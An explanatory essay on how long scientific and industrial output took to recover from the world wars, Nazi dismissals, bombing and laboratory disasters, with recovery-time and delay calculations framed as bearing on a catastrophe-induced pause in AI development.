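# How long science and technology take to recover from wars and pandemics, and what that implies for an involuntary AI pause

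## What a scientific setback is and how its length is measured

Wars, collapsing governments and epidemics have interrupted scientific research and industry many times. Bombs destroyed laboratories, scientists died or emigrated, ministries stopped paying salaries, and universities shut. Historians and economists have worked out how long the damage lasted in many of these cases, and their answers range from a few months to more than a generation. Here, a *setback* means a fall, caused by an outside shock, in the rate at which a country or the world produces research or technology.

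These cases bear on whether a catastrophe that stopped artificial intelligence (AI) development, such as a great war or a pandemic, would stop it for long enough to matter for alignment. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, while *capabilities research* makes the systems able to do more. People who fear that capabilities research is advancing faster than alignment research have an interest in anything that slows capabilities research. One thing that could slow it is an *involuntary pause*, a halt or slowdown imposed by a catastrophe rather than chosen. It is unclear whether such a pause would help alignment research overall, since the catastrophe would also affect the people who do it. To answer the question, we need to estimate how long such interruptions last, and the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a recovery.

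### Level, trend and frontier

Suppose a war cuts a country's research output to 40% of what it was, and output then grows by 10% a year. *Level recovery* is the moment when output returns to its pre-war amount. This happens when $0.4 \times 1.1^t = 1$, after about 9.6 years. But without the war, output would have kept growing. *Trend recovery* is the moment when output reaches what it would have been if its pre-war growth had continued. If that growth was 3% a year, trend recovery happens when $0.4 \times 1.1^t = 1.03^t$, after about 13.9 years.

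The time to trend recovery depends heavily on the growth rate assumed for the years before the war. With the same war and the same rebuilding, recovery takes 19.7 years if the old rate is set at 5% instead of 3%, about 50 years at 8%, and never happens at 10%. This matters because estimates of how fast science normally grows differ about as widely. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) cites estimates of growth in the yearly number of articles that range from about 5% to 8 or 9%. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combines four large publication databases and finds average growth of 4.10% a year since the seventeenth century, with different rates in different periods: 5.62% from 1815 to 1881, 3.78% from 1881 to 1952, and 5.08% since then. If the 1815–1881 trend is extended forward, science never recovered from the slowdown after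 1881, but if the baseline is the 1881–1952 trend, which both world wars helped to flatten, science recovered completely and went on to exceed it.

A country can also pass both tests and still be behind the *frontier*, the most advanced science or technology in use anywhere at a given time, which keeps moving while the country rebuilds. A steel industry may regain its old tonnage, and even its old growth path, while using furnaces of a design that its competitors have abandoned. Returning to the frontier is therefore a separate event, and dating it requires comparing the country's best work with the best work elsewhere, not just measuring the country's own output.

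### From recovery time to delay

For AI the interesting quantity is how much later some particular milestone arrives. *Delay* means the number of years by which a shock postpones a given technical milestone, and it is usually shorter than the recovery time, because research seldom stops completely for the whole of the recovery. Let $g(t)$ be the rate of progress $t$ years after the shock, as a share of the normal rate, and take the normal rate as constant. A year at rate $g$ then loses $1-g$ of a normal year's work, and the delay is the sum of these losses:

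$$D = \int_0^\infty \bigl(1 - g(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

Take a shock that stops progress entirely for two years, after which the rate climbs back to normal in a straight line over six. The dead years cost 2. The climb costs half of 6, because on average the field runs at half speed during it. So $D = 2 + 3 = 5$ years, although recovery took 8. (Strictly, this is the delay for a milestone some way off. One that lay a single normal year of work ahead when the shock came would arrive about 5.5 years later instead of one, a delay of 4.5. Anything three or more normal years ahead gets the full five.)

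If $g$ only returns to 1, $D$ stays at five years. The field makes up lost time only while $g$ is above 1. If the field in the example ran at 1.25 times its normal rate for four years, it would gain one year and $D$ would fall to 4. After twenty years at that rate, $D$ would be zero, and later advances would arrive when they would have without the catastrophe. The lasting delay therefore depends heavily on whether a rebound happens and how long it lasts, which can't be determined from the two recovery dates alone.

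The constant normal rate is a simplification. If progress would have sped up anyway, the setback is the horizontal gap between the curve of what happened and the curve of what would have happened without the disruption. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price measured roughly this for published papers in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951). He plotted cumulative totals, so a war appears as a kink after which the curve runs parallel to its old course but further to the right. For the mathematical theory of determinants and matrices, he found no disturbance in 1914–18 and a gap of about three years for 1940–45. That field's literature had grown by a roughly fixed number of papers a year since about 1880, so the normal rate was roughly constant and the formula applies. Losing three years out of five or six means that the field ran at 40 or 50% of its usual pace.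 The figure is less certain because Price changed sources just as the war began to affect the field, taking his counts for 1930–39 from the German bibliography *Zentralblatt für Mathematik* and those for 1940–49 from *Mathematical Reviews*.

The same calculation can be done more crudely for chemistry. *Chemical Abstracts* is a journal that has summarised the world's chemical papers and patents since 1907. According to the American Chemical Society's *Chemical Abstracts Service*, a history of the journal, it published 12,000 abstracts in its first year, reached its first million in 1939 and took another eighteen years to reach its second. Steady growth of about 5.5% a year fits the first two figures, and at that rate the second million would have taken about eleven years, so it came about seven years late. This estimate ignores the First World War and any effect of the Depression on growth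 in the 1930s, so five years would be about as defensible as seven. Still, it suggests that the Second World War delayed the published record of a large science by years, rather than months or decades.

### What paper counts show and what they hide

Nearly every long series of world publication counts dips twice, once around each world war. *A Century of Science* (2017) finds that the literature has doubled every twelve years since 1900, but that the wars disrupted this growth around 1915 and 1940. A 2014 article in Europhysics News compared a database of physics, engineering and information technology with the all-subject Web of Science and found the same two dips in both. Manuel Cardona and Werner Marx found them again in the Chemical Abstracts records for 1907 to 1960, which they used in *The disaster of the Nazi-power in science*. The existence of the dips is therefore not in much doubt,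 but their depth and what they measure are less certain.

Output fell furthest in individual journals. Cardona and Marx found that the two leading German physics journals, *Annalen der Physik* and *Zeitschrift für Physik*, went from hundreds of papers a year to about zero in 1945. The fall was smaller in the main American physics journal, the *Physical Review*. Perc (2013), in *Self-organization of progress across the century of physics*, found that it published nearly 100 papers a month before and after the Second World War and fewer than 10 during it.

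The American figure is absurd as a measure of research. Four years at a tenth of the normal rate would mean a delay of 3.6 years for American physics, yet American research as a whole was expanding in that period, and physicists were working on projects, such as the atomic bomb, that nobody was allowed to publish. Perc allows for this, writing that war slows science "or at least" hinders the spread of new knowledge, and Milojević likewise supposes that many physicists had turned to work that led to no published papers.

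Milojević measured the range of topics in physics separately from the number of papers. She broke the titles of articles in the American Physical Society's journals into phrases that correspond roughly to scientific concepts, then counted how many different phrases occur in a fixed quota of 10,000. Because the quota is fixed, the measure does not rise or fall just because more or fewer papers appear. By her count, averaged over two years to soften the monthly extremes, the number of physics papers fell five-fold during the war, but the range of topics did not shrink. In the 1970s, the number of papers stayed flat while the range of topics grew faster than in any other period she studied. The wartime result makes it hard to treat the five-fold drop in papers as a five-fold drop in what physicists learned, though it does not show that they learned as much as usual.

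The German paper count was near zero in 1945 partly because journals could not print. It also reflected a real loss of research, since the Nazi government had dismissed many of the country's physicists from 1933 on. The count does not separate the two causes. Secrecy and lost journals both make paper counts understate the research under way. When peace comes, the bias can reverse, because delayed manuscripts appear all at once and make the recovery look faster than it was. Price listed the unknown and variable lag between research and publication among the method's weaknesses, along with the unclear boundaries of fields and the equal counting of trivial and great papers.

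Whether a study finds a dip can depend on which journals it samples. Milojević found no wartime decline in astronomy papers, but *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) finds that the number of astronomers publishing dropped significantly from 1939, after only a modest dip in the First World War. The most likely explanation is that, of the four journals in Milojević's sample, the three that existed during the war were British or American, so losses in continental Europe would barely affect them. But Milojević also counts papers while the 2026 study counts authors, and the two grow at different rates even in peacetime. Between 1975 and 2025, the 2026 study finds, the number of authors grew by 4.3% a year, printed pages by 3.2% and papers by 2.0%, so the trend that a recovery has to return to depends on which of the three is counted.

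### Citations, patents and money

Citations look like a better measure, since they give more weight to papers that somebody later found useful. They are also the basis for the claim that world science recovered from both world wars without lasting loss. The information scientist Belver Griffith makes this claim in *Derek Price's Puzzles* (1988), using a graph in which Price had sorted all the citations made in 1961 by the publication year of the cited work. Works from the war years received far fewer citations than the long-run curve would predict, and the decline, trough and recovery were almost identical for the two wars. After each war the curve returned to where it would have been without the war, with "no displacement at all". Griffith would have expected growth to resume from the trough, leaving science permanently smaller, or, more plausibly, to resume from somewhere between the trough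 and the old curve after a quick partial rebound. He found the full recovery baffling because the First World War had killed a significant part of a generation of scientists in France, Britain and Germany, then the leading scientific countries.

The way Price measured the dips may explain part of the puzzle. By Griffith's own account, Price compared them with a best-fitting curve that he judged by eye. Such a curve will tend to run through the points on either side of each dip, so the return to the curve is partly a result of how he drew it. The finding is still informative, because a large permanent drop would have been hard to hide, but it doesn't justify Griffith's word "precisely". Even if Price is right, he has shown trend recovery only in the yearly *rate*. The papers that nobody wrote between 1914 and 1918 were still missing. In the formula, $g$ had returned to 1 without rising above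 it, so the delay remained.

Citation data can also mislead. Bornmann and Mutz write in their earlier *Growth rates of modern science* (2014) that the distribution of references across past years always reflects both the growth of the literature and its ageing, and that a fast-growing literature ages faster. A single famous paper can distort a series too. The peak that Cardona and Marx found for works published in 1951 comes from one biochemistry paper by O. H. Lowry, with about 280,000 citations, rather than from post-war recovery.

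Patents record inventions that somebody wanted to claim publicly. A firm that prefers secrecy files nothing, and a government at war can order an application kept secret. Patent counts can therefore miss secret wartime research, which is also the main defect of paper counts. Spending on research and development avoids this problem, at least when the budgets are open, but it measures what went into research rather than what came out. It also needs correcting for inflation, which wars tend to cause. The British economic series that Bornmann and colleagues set beside their publication counts is in uncorrected pounds, so rising prices appear in it as growth. Industrial output is the easiest measure to count but the furthest from research. A factory can recover by doubling its production of a ten-year-old design, even if its engineers have learned nothing new.

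These measures are still useful. Paper counts are most reliable over long periods of peace, or for comparing places under similar censorship, and least reliable during a war. It is reasonable to treat a fall in papers as a real setback when the number of working scientists also falls, or when the shortfall lasts long after censorship ends.

### One country or the whole world

The worldwide dips are averages over countries that fared very differently. In *Time series-based bibliometric analysis of the dynamics of scientific production*, Monroy and Diaz (2018) split the Scopus database by the country of the authors' institutions. In the Second World War, output fell most conspicuously in Germany, Japan and Italy, and more mildly in the United States, Canada and Britain. French output contracted before the others'. Monroy and Diaz attribute the general reduction to secrecy and to shortages of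 materials and people. Germany had been second only to the United States, but it began to decline in 1931, fell behind Britain and never regained its place. Regaining rank is harder than regaining a previous level of output, because other countries may have grown more in the meantime. Monroy and Diaz also report that German output rebounded faster after 1945 than Japan's, which in turn grew faster than that of most of the Allies.

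Country counts should be treated with even more caution than world counts, because they depend on the database having recorded where researchers worked. Between 1972 and 1974, Monroy and Diaz's counts jump by 148% in Germany, 248% in France and 670% in Spain. They consider new money for medical research, excitement over molecular biology and a possible increase in the number of journals, but find none of these explanations satisfactory. Such a large jump in so many countries at once looks more like a change in record-keeping than a change in science. If it had come in 1946, it might have been mistaken for a postwar recovery.

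The Second World War is less visible in worldwide publication counts than the national series would suggest. Bornmann and colleagues fitted a model to all publications together, with break points estimated from the data, and found that adding a separate period for the war barely improved the fit. They found a separate wartime decline, from 1936 to 1943, only in the physical and technical sciences. In the series for Britain, growth slowed to 2.62% a year between 1940 and 1948, then rose to 6.80% a year until 1959. Their method somewhat understates the war's effect because they fit curves to cumulative totals, in which even a year without any new papers would appear only as a flat stretch. Losses in Germany and Japan also have less effect on a world total that includes American publications.

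A setback in one country also ends differently from a setback at the frontier. If a country's technology stalls for five years while the rest of the world carries on, and the country then resumes its normal pace, it stays five years behind permanently. If it can instead advance at one and a half times the normal pace by copying what others worked out in the meantime, it closes the gap in ten years. This is *catch-up growth*, fast growth made possible by technology that already exists elsewhere, and it is the most dependable source of a $g$ above 1. A catastrophe that stopped every leading country at once would leave nobody ahead to copy from. Survivors could use the remaining papers and blueprints to rebuild what they had, but that would only return them to the old frontier, and new work beyond it would go at whatever pace they could manage. Recovery times from single countries, which make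 up most of the historical record, are therefore more likely to underestimate than to overestimate how long recovery from a worldwide halt would take.

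## Bombed laboratories and dismissed scientists in Germany

Germany lost scientists, buildings and journals within a dozen years, and these losses together caused the wartime collapse of its publishing. To find out which loss took longest to repair, we can compare university departments in Germany and Austria, because some suffered one loss much more than the others. Between 1933 and 1940 the Nazi government dismissed much of the staff in some departments and few in others, and between 1942 and 1945 Allied bombs wrecked a different set of departments.

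The dismissals began in April 1933 with a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included German professors. They spread to Austria after Germany annexed it in 1938. The University of Göttingen, then one of the world's leading centres of mathematics and physics, lost the mathematicians Richard Courant and Emmy Noether and the physicist Max Born. A department with no Jewish scientists, however, might lose nobody. The bombing was also uneven, since a raid could burn out a chemistry institute and spare a mathematics institute a few streets away.

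The economist Fabian Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, treated both events as natural experiments, meaning events that hit some places and spared similar ones, so that comparing the two groups shows the effect. He wanted to compare how much *human capital* (the skills and knowledge of trained people) and *physical capital* (the buildings, machines and equipment they use) matter. He followed the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments of German and Austrian universities using data from 1926, 1931, 1940, 1950, 1961, 1970 and 1980.

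### One regression for two shocks

For each department, Waldinger needed the share of its scientists that the government dismissed and the share of its facilities that bombs destroyed. He then estimated how strongly each share was related to the department's output at later dates. In its simplest form, the regression is:

$$Y_{dt} = \alpha_d + \lambda_t + \beta_t H_d + \gamma_t B_d + \varepsilon_{dt}$$

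Here $Y_{dt}$ is the research output of department $d$ at date $t$, $H_d$ is the share of scientists it lost and $B_d$ is the share of facilities it lost. The term $\alpha_d$ covers permanent differences between departments, such as belonging to a rich university, $\lambda_t$ covers changes common to all departments at each date, and $\varepsilon_{dt}$ is chance. The quantities of interest are $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$, which can differ from date to date. They show how much more a department's output had fallen, for each unit of loss, since the last observation before the shock, which is 1931 for the dismissals and 1940 for the bombing.

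As a hypothetical example, suppose a department that lost 20% of its scientists fell from 1.0 on the output scale in 1931 to 0.3 in 1950, while one that lost nobody fell from 0.4 to 0.1. The regression puts the second department's fall of 0.3 into $\lambda_{1950}$ and attributes the remaining 0.4 of the first department's fall to the dismissals, or 0.2 for each tenth of the staff lost. The first department's original lead goes into $\alpha_d$, which matters because some of the departments that lost most, including Göttingen, had been among the best.

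The comparison is convincing only if the departments would have followed parallel trends without the dismissals and bombing. There are good reasons to think they would have, since the government dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics rather than the progress of their research, and bomber crews had no reason to target departments based on whether they were improving or declining. However, the only observations before the dismissals are from 1926 and 1931, so it would be hard to tell if the departments that later lost the most had already begun to decline in the late 1920s.

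### How much each loss cost, and for how long

Waldinger found that when a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and was still lower in 1980, when his data end. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the difference had disappeared by 1961. His 2012 draft of *Bombs, Brains, and Science* has nearly the same estimates, 0.21 and 0.05.

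A standard deviation measures how far departments typically lie from the average. If the effect is proportional to the loss, a department that lost half its scientists fell by one standard deviation, and one that lost half its buildings would have fallen by a quarter of one. On a bell curve, a fall of one standard deviation takes a department from ahead of five in six of its rivals to the middle. This is only a rough picture, because a few departments publish a large share of all papers and the real distribution is therefore lopsided.

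These units can't be converted directly into the $g$ of the delay formula, because they measure distances between departments rather than shares of normal output. A count of missing papers is closer to $g$. In a 2013 draft, Waldinger estimated that German and Austrian science lost 9,576 papers to the dismissals and 1,028 to the bombing, a ratio of about nine to one.

Most of that gap comes from how long the effects lasted. If the effect of losing 10% of the scientists stayed at 0.2 standard deviations from 1935 to 1980, it adds up to 9 standard-deviation-years. If the effect of losing 10% of the facilities faded in a straight line from 1945 to 1961, it adds up to 0.4. Even if it stayed at full strength until 1961 and then disappeared, it would add up to only 0.8. For equal percentage losses, the total effect of losing scientists was therefore 11 to 23 times as large, although the immediate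 effect was only four times as large. The gap in actual papers was smaller, probably because the share of buildings destroyed by bombs was larger than the share of scientists dismissed by the government.

### Why the loss of people lasted

The dismissals still mattered in 1980, even though a university can fill a vacant chair within a few years and nearly everyone the government dismissed in 1933 would have retired by then anyway. For the damage to last that long, one generation of staff must somehow have passed it on to the next.

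In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger found no sign that losing colleagues, even very good ones, reduced the quantity or quality of what the remaining scientists published. He used records of the scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938. These end five years after the first dismissals, so he could have missed a slow decline, but not a large immediate one.

He favours hiring as the explanation. After the dismissals, the affected departments appointed weaker scientists than before. Losing a star scientist did far more harm than losing an ordinary one, because stars "are key for attracting other successful scientists". A promising physicist who would have come to work near Born went elsewhere, and the department appointed a weaker candidate, who was then less able to attract good people to the next vacancy. A damaged building, once repaired, does not make later buildings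 worse in this way.

The structure of German universities probably strengthened this effect. According to the historian Alan Beyerchen, in *Trends in the Twentieth-Century German Research Enterprise*, each subject at a university traditionally had one full professor, who ran its research institute almost as a private domain. First-rate researchers could demand expensive conditions before accepting a chair, with a whole state's resources behind the offer. Losing one professor could therefore change who controlled the institute, what it worked on and how much money it had. The occupying powers removed Nazi staff after 1945 but left the universities' structure basically intact, so it was still in place when the survivors made the post-war appointments. A department with a dozen professors of equal standing might recover more easily from losing one.

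Another reason to be careful about applying the result to other kinds of loss is that the Nazis also screened new professors. Beyerchen describes three checks a candidate had to pass: the education ministry examined his professional record, party headquarters examined his politics, and the party's ideology chief examined his beliefs. Departments that lost many people in 1933 had many posts to fill under these rules, while departments that lost nobody could wait. The screening, rather than the loss of stars, may therefore explain some of the fall in the quality of hires. An epidemic that killed the same scientists might do less damage if the country then appointed the best applicants. But it could also do more, because the dead cannot return or train students abroad, as many of the dismissed scientists did.

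### What comparing departments leaves out

The regression measures how far a damaged department fell behind the others. It leaves out anything that held all departments back equally, such as hunger, lost journals, years of isolation and the Allied controls on research, because $\lambda_t$ absorbs those effects. If the expulsions made Germany as a whole a less attractive place to learn physics, even departments that lost nobody suffered, and the estimate of 9,576 missing papers is too low.

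But the hiring explanation also implies that 9,576 could be too high. A good candidate who avoided Göttingen may have gone to Munich instead, which would widen the gap between the two universities without reducing the number of papers Germany produced. Part of the apparent loss could therefore be a lasting change in where scientists worked within Germany. The department figures alone don't show which error is larger.

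The world's loss was certainly smaller than Germany's. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or the United States, so papers that would have come from Göttingen were published from elsewhere. Waldinger's findings are evidence of how long the damage to an institution lasts when its people leave, but they do not mean that the scientific frontier moved more slowly for fifty years.

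The university departments he studied were also only one part of German research. Industrial laboratories, government laboratories and the Kaiser Wilhelm Society (a network of research institutes founded in 1911 and renamed after Max Planck after the Second World War) lay outside the universities. Beyerchen argues that these newer institutions, more than the universities, were the key to Germany's scientific success before 1914. A chemistry department's recovery is therefore weak evidence of how a chemical company's laboratory recovered.

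Waldinger's first two observations after the bombing are for 1950 and 1961, so we know only that the bombed departments caught up between five and sixteen years after the war. Because the initial effect was small, it would soon have become impossible to distinguish from zero as it shrank, even if some of it remained.

"Recovered" here is closest to trend recovery, with the undamaged departments used to estimate how the bombed ones would have done without the bombing. But the undamaged departments were in a defeated and impoverished country, and they did far worse than one could have expected of German science in 1930. A bombed department could catch up with them while both remained well behind the frontier.

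### Germany as a whole

Seeing the part that Waldinger's comparison leaves out requires comparing Germany with other countries. *A natural experiment reveals the impact of geopolitical shocks on the trajectory* (Zhou, Akbaritabar and colleagues, 2026) does this with journal publications and regional economic data for East and West Germany over the past sixty years, using Austria and Switzerland as controls. It finds that research organisations in East and West Germany recovered from the war similarly, although the East had a planned economy under Soviet control and the West had a market economy with American aid.

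This result is easier to explain if the speed of recovery depends more on what survived than on the political system, since the two halves of Germany had inherited the same university tradition and lost scientists under the same law. Zhou and colleagues take it as a sign that strong research systems are resilient to shocks.

The comparison is better suited to showing whether East and West diverged than to dating their recovery. Its sixty years of data begin only in the mid-1960s, about two decades after the war, when the bombed departments Waldinger studied had already caught up. Austria is also an awkward control for the war itself, because it went through the same dismissals and bombing, and Waldinger counts its departments among the victims. If Germany and Austria had both permanently lost a fifth of their potential output, comparing them would show no loss. Neutral Switzerland is the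 better control for the war. Austria is more useful for studying the partition of Germany and its reunification in 1990, the researchers' main interest.

The country's size partly explains how Germany could be this resilient and still, as Monroy and Diaz found in the previous section, fall behind Britain in publications and never regain its place. Beyerchen points out that Imperial Germany had about 60 million inhabitants in 1910, two-thirds as many as the United States. West Germany also had about 60 million in the 1980s, but that was only a quarter of the American population. It could have fully recovered its output per person and still ranked lower than before. The fall in rank is therefore weak evidence of a permanent scientific loss, though such a loss is still possible.

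Zhou and colleagues also found strong evidence of the Matthew effect among West German institutions, and less among East German ones. The Matthew effect is the tendency of those already ahead to gain more, because a famous institution can more easily attract money, students and staff. This may explain how the country recovered while single departments suffered lasting damage. If advantages accumulate, a department that fell behind in 1933 can still be behind in 1980, while the resources it failed to attract help its rivals and the national total recovers.

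A large volume of research can also hide a change in its content. After German reunification, East German institutions changed what they worked on when West Germans took control of the research system. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a system can be remodelled within about a decade. Two countries that publish the same number of papers before and after a shock may therefore have lost very different amounts of expertise in the subjects they used to study.

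### Fires, floods and equipment that nobody sells

A newer study suggests that some laboratory equipment is harder to replace than Waldinger's result implies. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines laboratories that suffered fires, floods, break-ins by animal-rights activists and technical failures. It distinguishes *generic* equipment, which a laboratory can buy, from *specialised* equipment and material, which scientists make themselves for a particular line of research. Specialised material includes home-built instruments, collections of specimens and genetically engineered animals.

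In January 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two laboratories that did cancer-related research. The university put the cost at four million dollars. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years of work, and that replacing them might take just as long.

The researchers searched news archives, accident databases and an activist group's diary, and found 296 such events. They kept those between 1980 and 2012 that did real damage to research and were not caused by the scientists' own carelessness. They also dropped events in which scientists were killed or injured, to separate the effect of losing equipment from that of losing people. To fill in the gaps, they sent a questionnaire to about 16,000 scientists, of whom 1,475 answered. They ended up with 102 events, which directly affected 249 laboratories in North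 America, Western Europe and Australia.

They then paired each affected laboratory head with a scientist elsewhere who worked in the same area, had started publishing at about the same time, had published about as much and belonged to a similarly ranked institution. The final sample has 488 people, half of them affected. They estimated the effect of a disaster as the change in an affected scientist's output minus the change in the partner's output over the same years. For example, if the affected scientist went from ten papers to eight while the partner went from ten to eleven, the estimated effect would be a loss of three papers.

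On average, the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers than they otherwise would have, or 18% fewer when papers are weighted by impact. Their output showed no sign of recovery twenty years later. Over those two decades, a lasting 16% loss amounts to a little over three normal years of work per scientist. The loss was about twice as large for papers in the top 5% by quality as for those in the bottom half, so a simple count of papers understates the damage.

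Several details suggest that the missing equipment caused the fall. Scientists whose losses were under $100,000 were virtually unaffected, as were colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories had escaped damage. The fall was concentrated in papers that listed the head of the laboratory as last author, who in most sciences is the person who provides the laboratory, rather than as first author, who usually does most of the work. Baruffaldi and Gaessler looked for evidence that job changes, loss of staff or damage to reputation explained the fall, and found none.

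The news reports and survey responses might overrepresent disasters that ruined careers, which would make the average loss look more persistent than it is. Serious bias from the press is unlikely, because in more than 80% of cases the coverage appeared within ten days of the event, before anybody could know the long-term consequences, and the sample overlaps almost perfectly with official American incident records. Bias from the survey is harder to rule out, since a scientist who recovered quickly may have had less reason to answer it.

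Scientists who lost only generic equipment published less for two years at most, but the drop was permanent for those who lost specialised equipment. These scientists also changed research direction, as shown by a larger share of new keywords in their papers.

### Why rebuilding does not restore what was lost

Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain the permanent loss with a small model. A scientist begins with a stock $K_g$ of generic equipment, which becomes outdated at a rate $\theta$. The scientist spends a share $i$ of the working day using it to build specialised equipment $K$ for one topic, and the rest of the day doing research:

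$$\frac{dK}{dt} = i\,K_g, \qquad R = (1-i)\,A\,K^{\beta}$$

$R$ is research output, and $A$ is the topic's productivity, which also declines at the rate $\theta$ as its best questions run out. The exponent $\beta$ sets how strongly output depends on specialised equipment. In this model, the best plan is to build equipment first and then do only research.

Take $\beta = 1$, a long career and equipment that loses 7% of its value a year. The building phase then lasts about ten years. Suppose a fire destroys all the specialised equipment on the day it is finished. By then the generic equipment has lost half its value, so another ten years of building produces only half as much, and the scientist's output settles at half of what it would have been. (The real average loss was much smaller, partly because few fires destroy everything.)

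The scientist can avoid this by changing topic. In this example, changing before the fire would have been worthwhile only if the new topic was more than four times as productive as the old one, because it meant abandoning ten years of accumulated equipment. After the fire there is no equipment left to abandon, so switching to any more productive topic is worthwhile. A fire therefore does the least lasting harm to scientists whose topic was already becoming less productive. The researchers' findings match this. In older laboratories, output fell for a while and then recovered, and scientists changed direction the most. Scientists in newer laboratories kept to their topics, and their output did not recover. Scientists in very old laboratories who lost only off-the-shelf equipment became more productive, presumably because they got modern replacements.

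Laboratory age is a rough measure, though. Baruffaldi and Gaessler count it from the year the laboratory's head joined the institution, and heads who have been there longer also tend to be more senior, with more money and more collaborators. The researchers accept that these advantages may explain part of the recovery.

### Fitting the two studies together

Waldinger found that bombed departments recovered within sixteen years, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler found that individual scientists whose laboratories burned had not recovered after twenty. Both findings can be true because a department, as Baruffaldi and Gaessler point out, can recover by renovating or by replacing its staff. A chemist whose apparatus burned in 1944 may never have regained his old productivity, but by 1961 a younger chemist with new apparatus may have held his post.

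Specialised equipment also blurs the distinction between people and things. It takes one person years to make, and nobody else can supply it. In that respect it is more like a skill than a building, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler adapted their model from economic theories of how people acquire skills. Losing a physicist or a collection of mice is a loss of this kind, and such losses seem to last longest.

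Generic equipment is easy to replace only while suppliers are still selling it. The modern laboratories that recovered within two years were in rich countries at peace, where a scientist could order a new centrifuge or borrow a colleague's. A German department in 1945 had to rebuild while its suppliers, its neighbours and the government that funded it were all in trouble. That may be why the bombed departments took at least five years to recover, and perhaps as many as sixteen, when a laboratory damaged in an isolated fire would have recovered in two.

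## How industry recovered in West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union after 1945

German laboratories had trouble buying equipment in 1945 because German industry had collapsed. It recovered much sooner than people at the time expected. In June 1947, the American military government forecast that just repairing the damaged homes in its part of Germany would take about thirty years, and that restoring housing to pre-war standards would take forty to sixty. But West German GDP grew by nearly 8% a year between 1950 and 1959, faster than anywhere else in Europe. Japan's industry fell further and took longer to recover. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people, but it tested an atomic bomb four years after the war ended.

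### How far output fell and when it came back

At the start of 1946, German industry produced barely a fifth of what it had before the war, according to *The Audit of Defeat*. In *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008) put the 1948 GDP of the three western occupation zones at 64% of its 1938 level. West German industrial output passed its 1936 level in 1950, about five years after the surrender.

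GDP took longer to return to its trend, the level it would have reached without the war, than to regain its 1938 level. This can be illustrated by assuming that GDP rose from 64% of its 1938 level in 1948 to 100% in 1951, then grew by 8% a year. It would then have returned to trend in about 1955 if trend growth was 2% a year, in 1959 if it was 3%, and in 1964 at the earliest if it was 4%.

Some independent evidence supports a date near 1960. Carlin's *West German Growth and Institutions 1945-90* compares West Germany with other countries and finds that catch-up and the growth of labour and capital cannot fully explain its growth in the 1950s. They leave no unexplained growth from 1960 to 1973. If the unexplained growth in the 1950s was a rebound from the war, the rebound had ended by about 1960.

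*A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2008) reports that Japan's manufacturing output fell by 87% between 1941 and 1946. Machinery fell by 94% and metals by 92%, but processed food by only 40%. The paper says output regained its earlier level in the early 1960s and its earlier trend near the end of that decade, but it mentions these dates only in passing, to justify where its data end. The first date is also late for some industries, partly because it measures recovery against the peak of a war economy. Japanese steel output matched its wartime peak of about 7.7 million tonnes in 1953.

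Soviet tonnages are more reliable than the official index of industrial output, which used prices from the 1920s and exaggerated growth. Official figures show steel output falling from 18.3 million tonnes in 1940 to about 8 million in 1942, when Germany occupied the regions that had made more than half of the country's steel. Output rose to 12.3 million tonnes in 1945 and 18.6 million in 1948.

It is much less clear when Soviet steel output regained its trend, because the answer depends on which prewar years set the trend. Output grew by about 13% a year between 1928 and 1940, during Stalin's first five-year plans, and it never returned to that path. But it grew by only about 1% a year between 1937 and 1940, and by that trend it recovered in 1949.

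| Country | Depth of the fall | Level recovery | Trend recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Industrial output at about a fifth of its pre-war level in early 1946 | 1950 | About 1960, or 1955 with slow assumed growth |
| Japan | Manufacturing down 87% from 1941 to 1946 | 1953 for steel, early 1960s for all manufacturing | Late 1960s |
| Soviet Union | Steel down by more than half from 1940 to 1942 | 1948 for steel | 1949 or never, depending on the baseline |

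### Idle plant and destroyed plant

The machines survived much better than these figures suggest. *The Audit of Defeat* cites estimates that bombing and ground fighting destroyed 17.4% of West German industry's capital and seriously damaged only 6.5% of its machinery and equipment. After the war, the Allies dismantled factories for reparations, which affected assets worth about another 4% of the capital stock. Firms that expected to lose their plant also stopped repairing it, which reduced the capital stock by almost another 3%.

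German industry had also invested heavily during the war. It owned about 1.3 million machine tools in 1938 and 2.1 million in 1943, and many factories ran only one shift a day. Eichengreen and Ritschl report that industrial capacity in West Germany was more than a third above its 1936 level in mid-1944, and still 13% above it in 1948. GDP that year was a third below its pre-war level.

Their figures allow a rough split between missing capital and idle capital. Economists often describe output with an equation like this one:

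$$y = A\,k^{1/3}$$

Here $y$ is output per head, $k$ is capital per head, and $A$ is total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its labour and capital. Between 1944 and 1946, capital per head in West Germany fell by 31%, partly because refugees had increased the population. That fall alone would have lowered output per head by 12%, since $0.69^{1/3} \approx 0.88$. But output per head fell by 47% a year for two years, to 28% of its starting level. So $A$ must have fallen to about $0.28 / 0.88 = 0.32$ of its starting level, a loss of just over two-thirds. Eichengreen and Ritschl calculate that $A$ fell by 12% in Britain over the same period.

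The fall of two-thirds in two years probably happened because factories could not get coal, parts or workers, since German engineers cannot have forgotten how to make things in that time. From mid-1944, Allied bombers concentrated on railways, fuel and electric power. Between August 1944 and February 1945, coal production in the Ruhr, Germany's main mining district, fell by more than half, yet stockpiles of coal and coke there grew fivefold because trains and barges could not take them away. In 1947, West German coal production was still only 52% of its 1938 level.

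The loss of housing had a similar effect. Vonyó (2012), in *The bombing of Germany*, compared West German regions between 1939 and 1950 and found that ruined urban housing kept workers out of the cities, so factories there ran below capacity. Millions of people were stuck in the countryside, where they had homes but often no work. Even a factory with intact machines might therefore have to wait for nearby housing to be rebuilt before it could run at full capacity.

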